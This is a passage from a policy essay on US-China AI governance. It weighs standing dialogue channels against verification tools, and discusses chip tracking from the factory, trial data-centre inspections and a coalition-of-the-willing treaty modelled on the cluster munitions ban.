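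The R Street Institute also advises negotiators to avoid "verifiable metrics". If negotiators followed this advice, they would never find out whether a limit could be verified, and the objection that nobody can verify one would remain true only because nobody had tried.

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit in the United States, put more weight on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two governments need to talk regularly. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground. They consider this work the foundation for serious dialogue.

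The best argument for this approach is that governments can't set up a channel in the middle of the crisis they need it for. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the two countries' maritime safety talks. They say such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* suggests starting with information that neither country loses much by sharing and building up to technical cooperation.

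The maritime talks are also a warning, because they lapsed during the dispute over Taiwan, when they might have been most useful, and they have never led to inspections. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, talking is the only option for now, but there is little reason to expect it to lead to verification by itself.

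Verification researchers think that better tools could change what governments are willing to discuss. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, which new methods of checking missiles helped make possible. It is easier for a minister to choose between several tested methods than to rely on an untested idea in a research paper.

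Daley replies that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent won't accept monitoring, however good the equipment is. The INF Treaty partly supports his reply, since it also depended on Soviet leaders changing their minds about inspections.

Daley also describes how better tools can make agreement harder. Suppose a data centre reports only its total computing time each week. A rival with good analytical software could combine those totals with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. The government running the data centre then reports less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

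He proposes limiting what each monitoring method can reveal and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. He wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test the methods together before negotiators commit to positions. Testing could begin without a treaty, through separate national exercises or unofficial ones, and the results would give negotiators something definite to discuss.

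Governments could lose more by waiting for perfect tools than by starting with a basic, imperfect register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every untracked chip that leaves a factory before then makes that search harder. Tracking is also easier while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period is ending.

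### A coalition of the willing

Wan and colleagues propose going ahead without governments that object. Their model is the process that produced the ban on cluster munitions, which set a deadline and allowed votes. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode when they land but can kill civilians later. In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished it in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it that December.

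Wan and colleagues want a similar process for autonomous weapons. Their best argument is that a majority can set a standard while the main military powers still refuse to negotiate, and that the standard may then spread. The Geneva talks have continued for more than a decade without producing any limits, so the willing governments seem to have little to lose by trying.

A coalition of willing states could still end up with a treaty that leaves out the countries that matter most. Russia and Ukraine never joined the ban on cluster munitions, and both have used them since 2022. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it felt threatened by Russia. The cluster munitions process also produced very little verification. Wan and colleagues found that the most durable inspection systems came from adversaries who stood to lose a great deal if cheating went undetected, and a coalition of willing states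 includes few adversaries.

A coalition might have more influence over a training cap than over weapons. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Two of the three companies that make the necessary memory are South Korean. If the Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean governments agreed to track chips from the factory, they could learn where most new ones went, even if China did not consent. This would be much harder without American consent, because American companies design many of the chips and Washington has a lot of influence over all three governments.

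Willing governments could also inspect each other's data centres as a trial. They would learn how long it takes to count the chips, which secrets the inspectors pick up by accident and how often a re-run gives the wrong answer. Friendly governments have little reason to cheat, so they would need to pay a team to hide a training run and see whether the inspectors found it.
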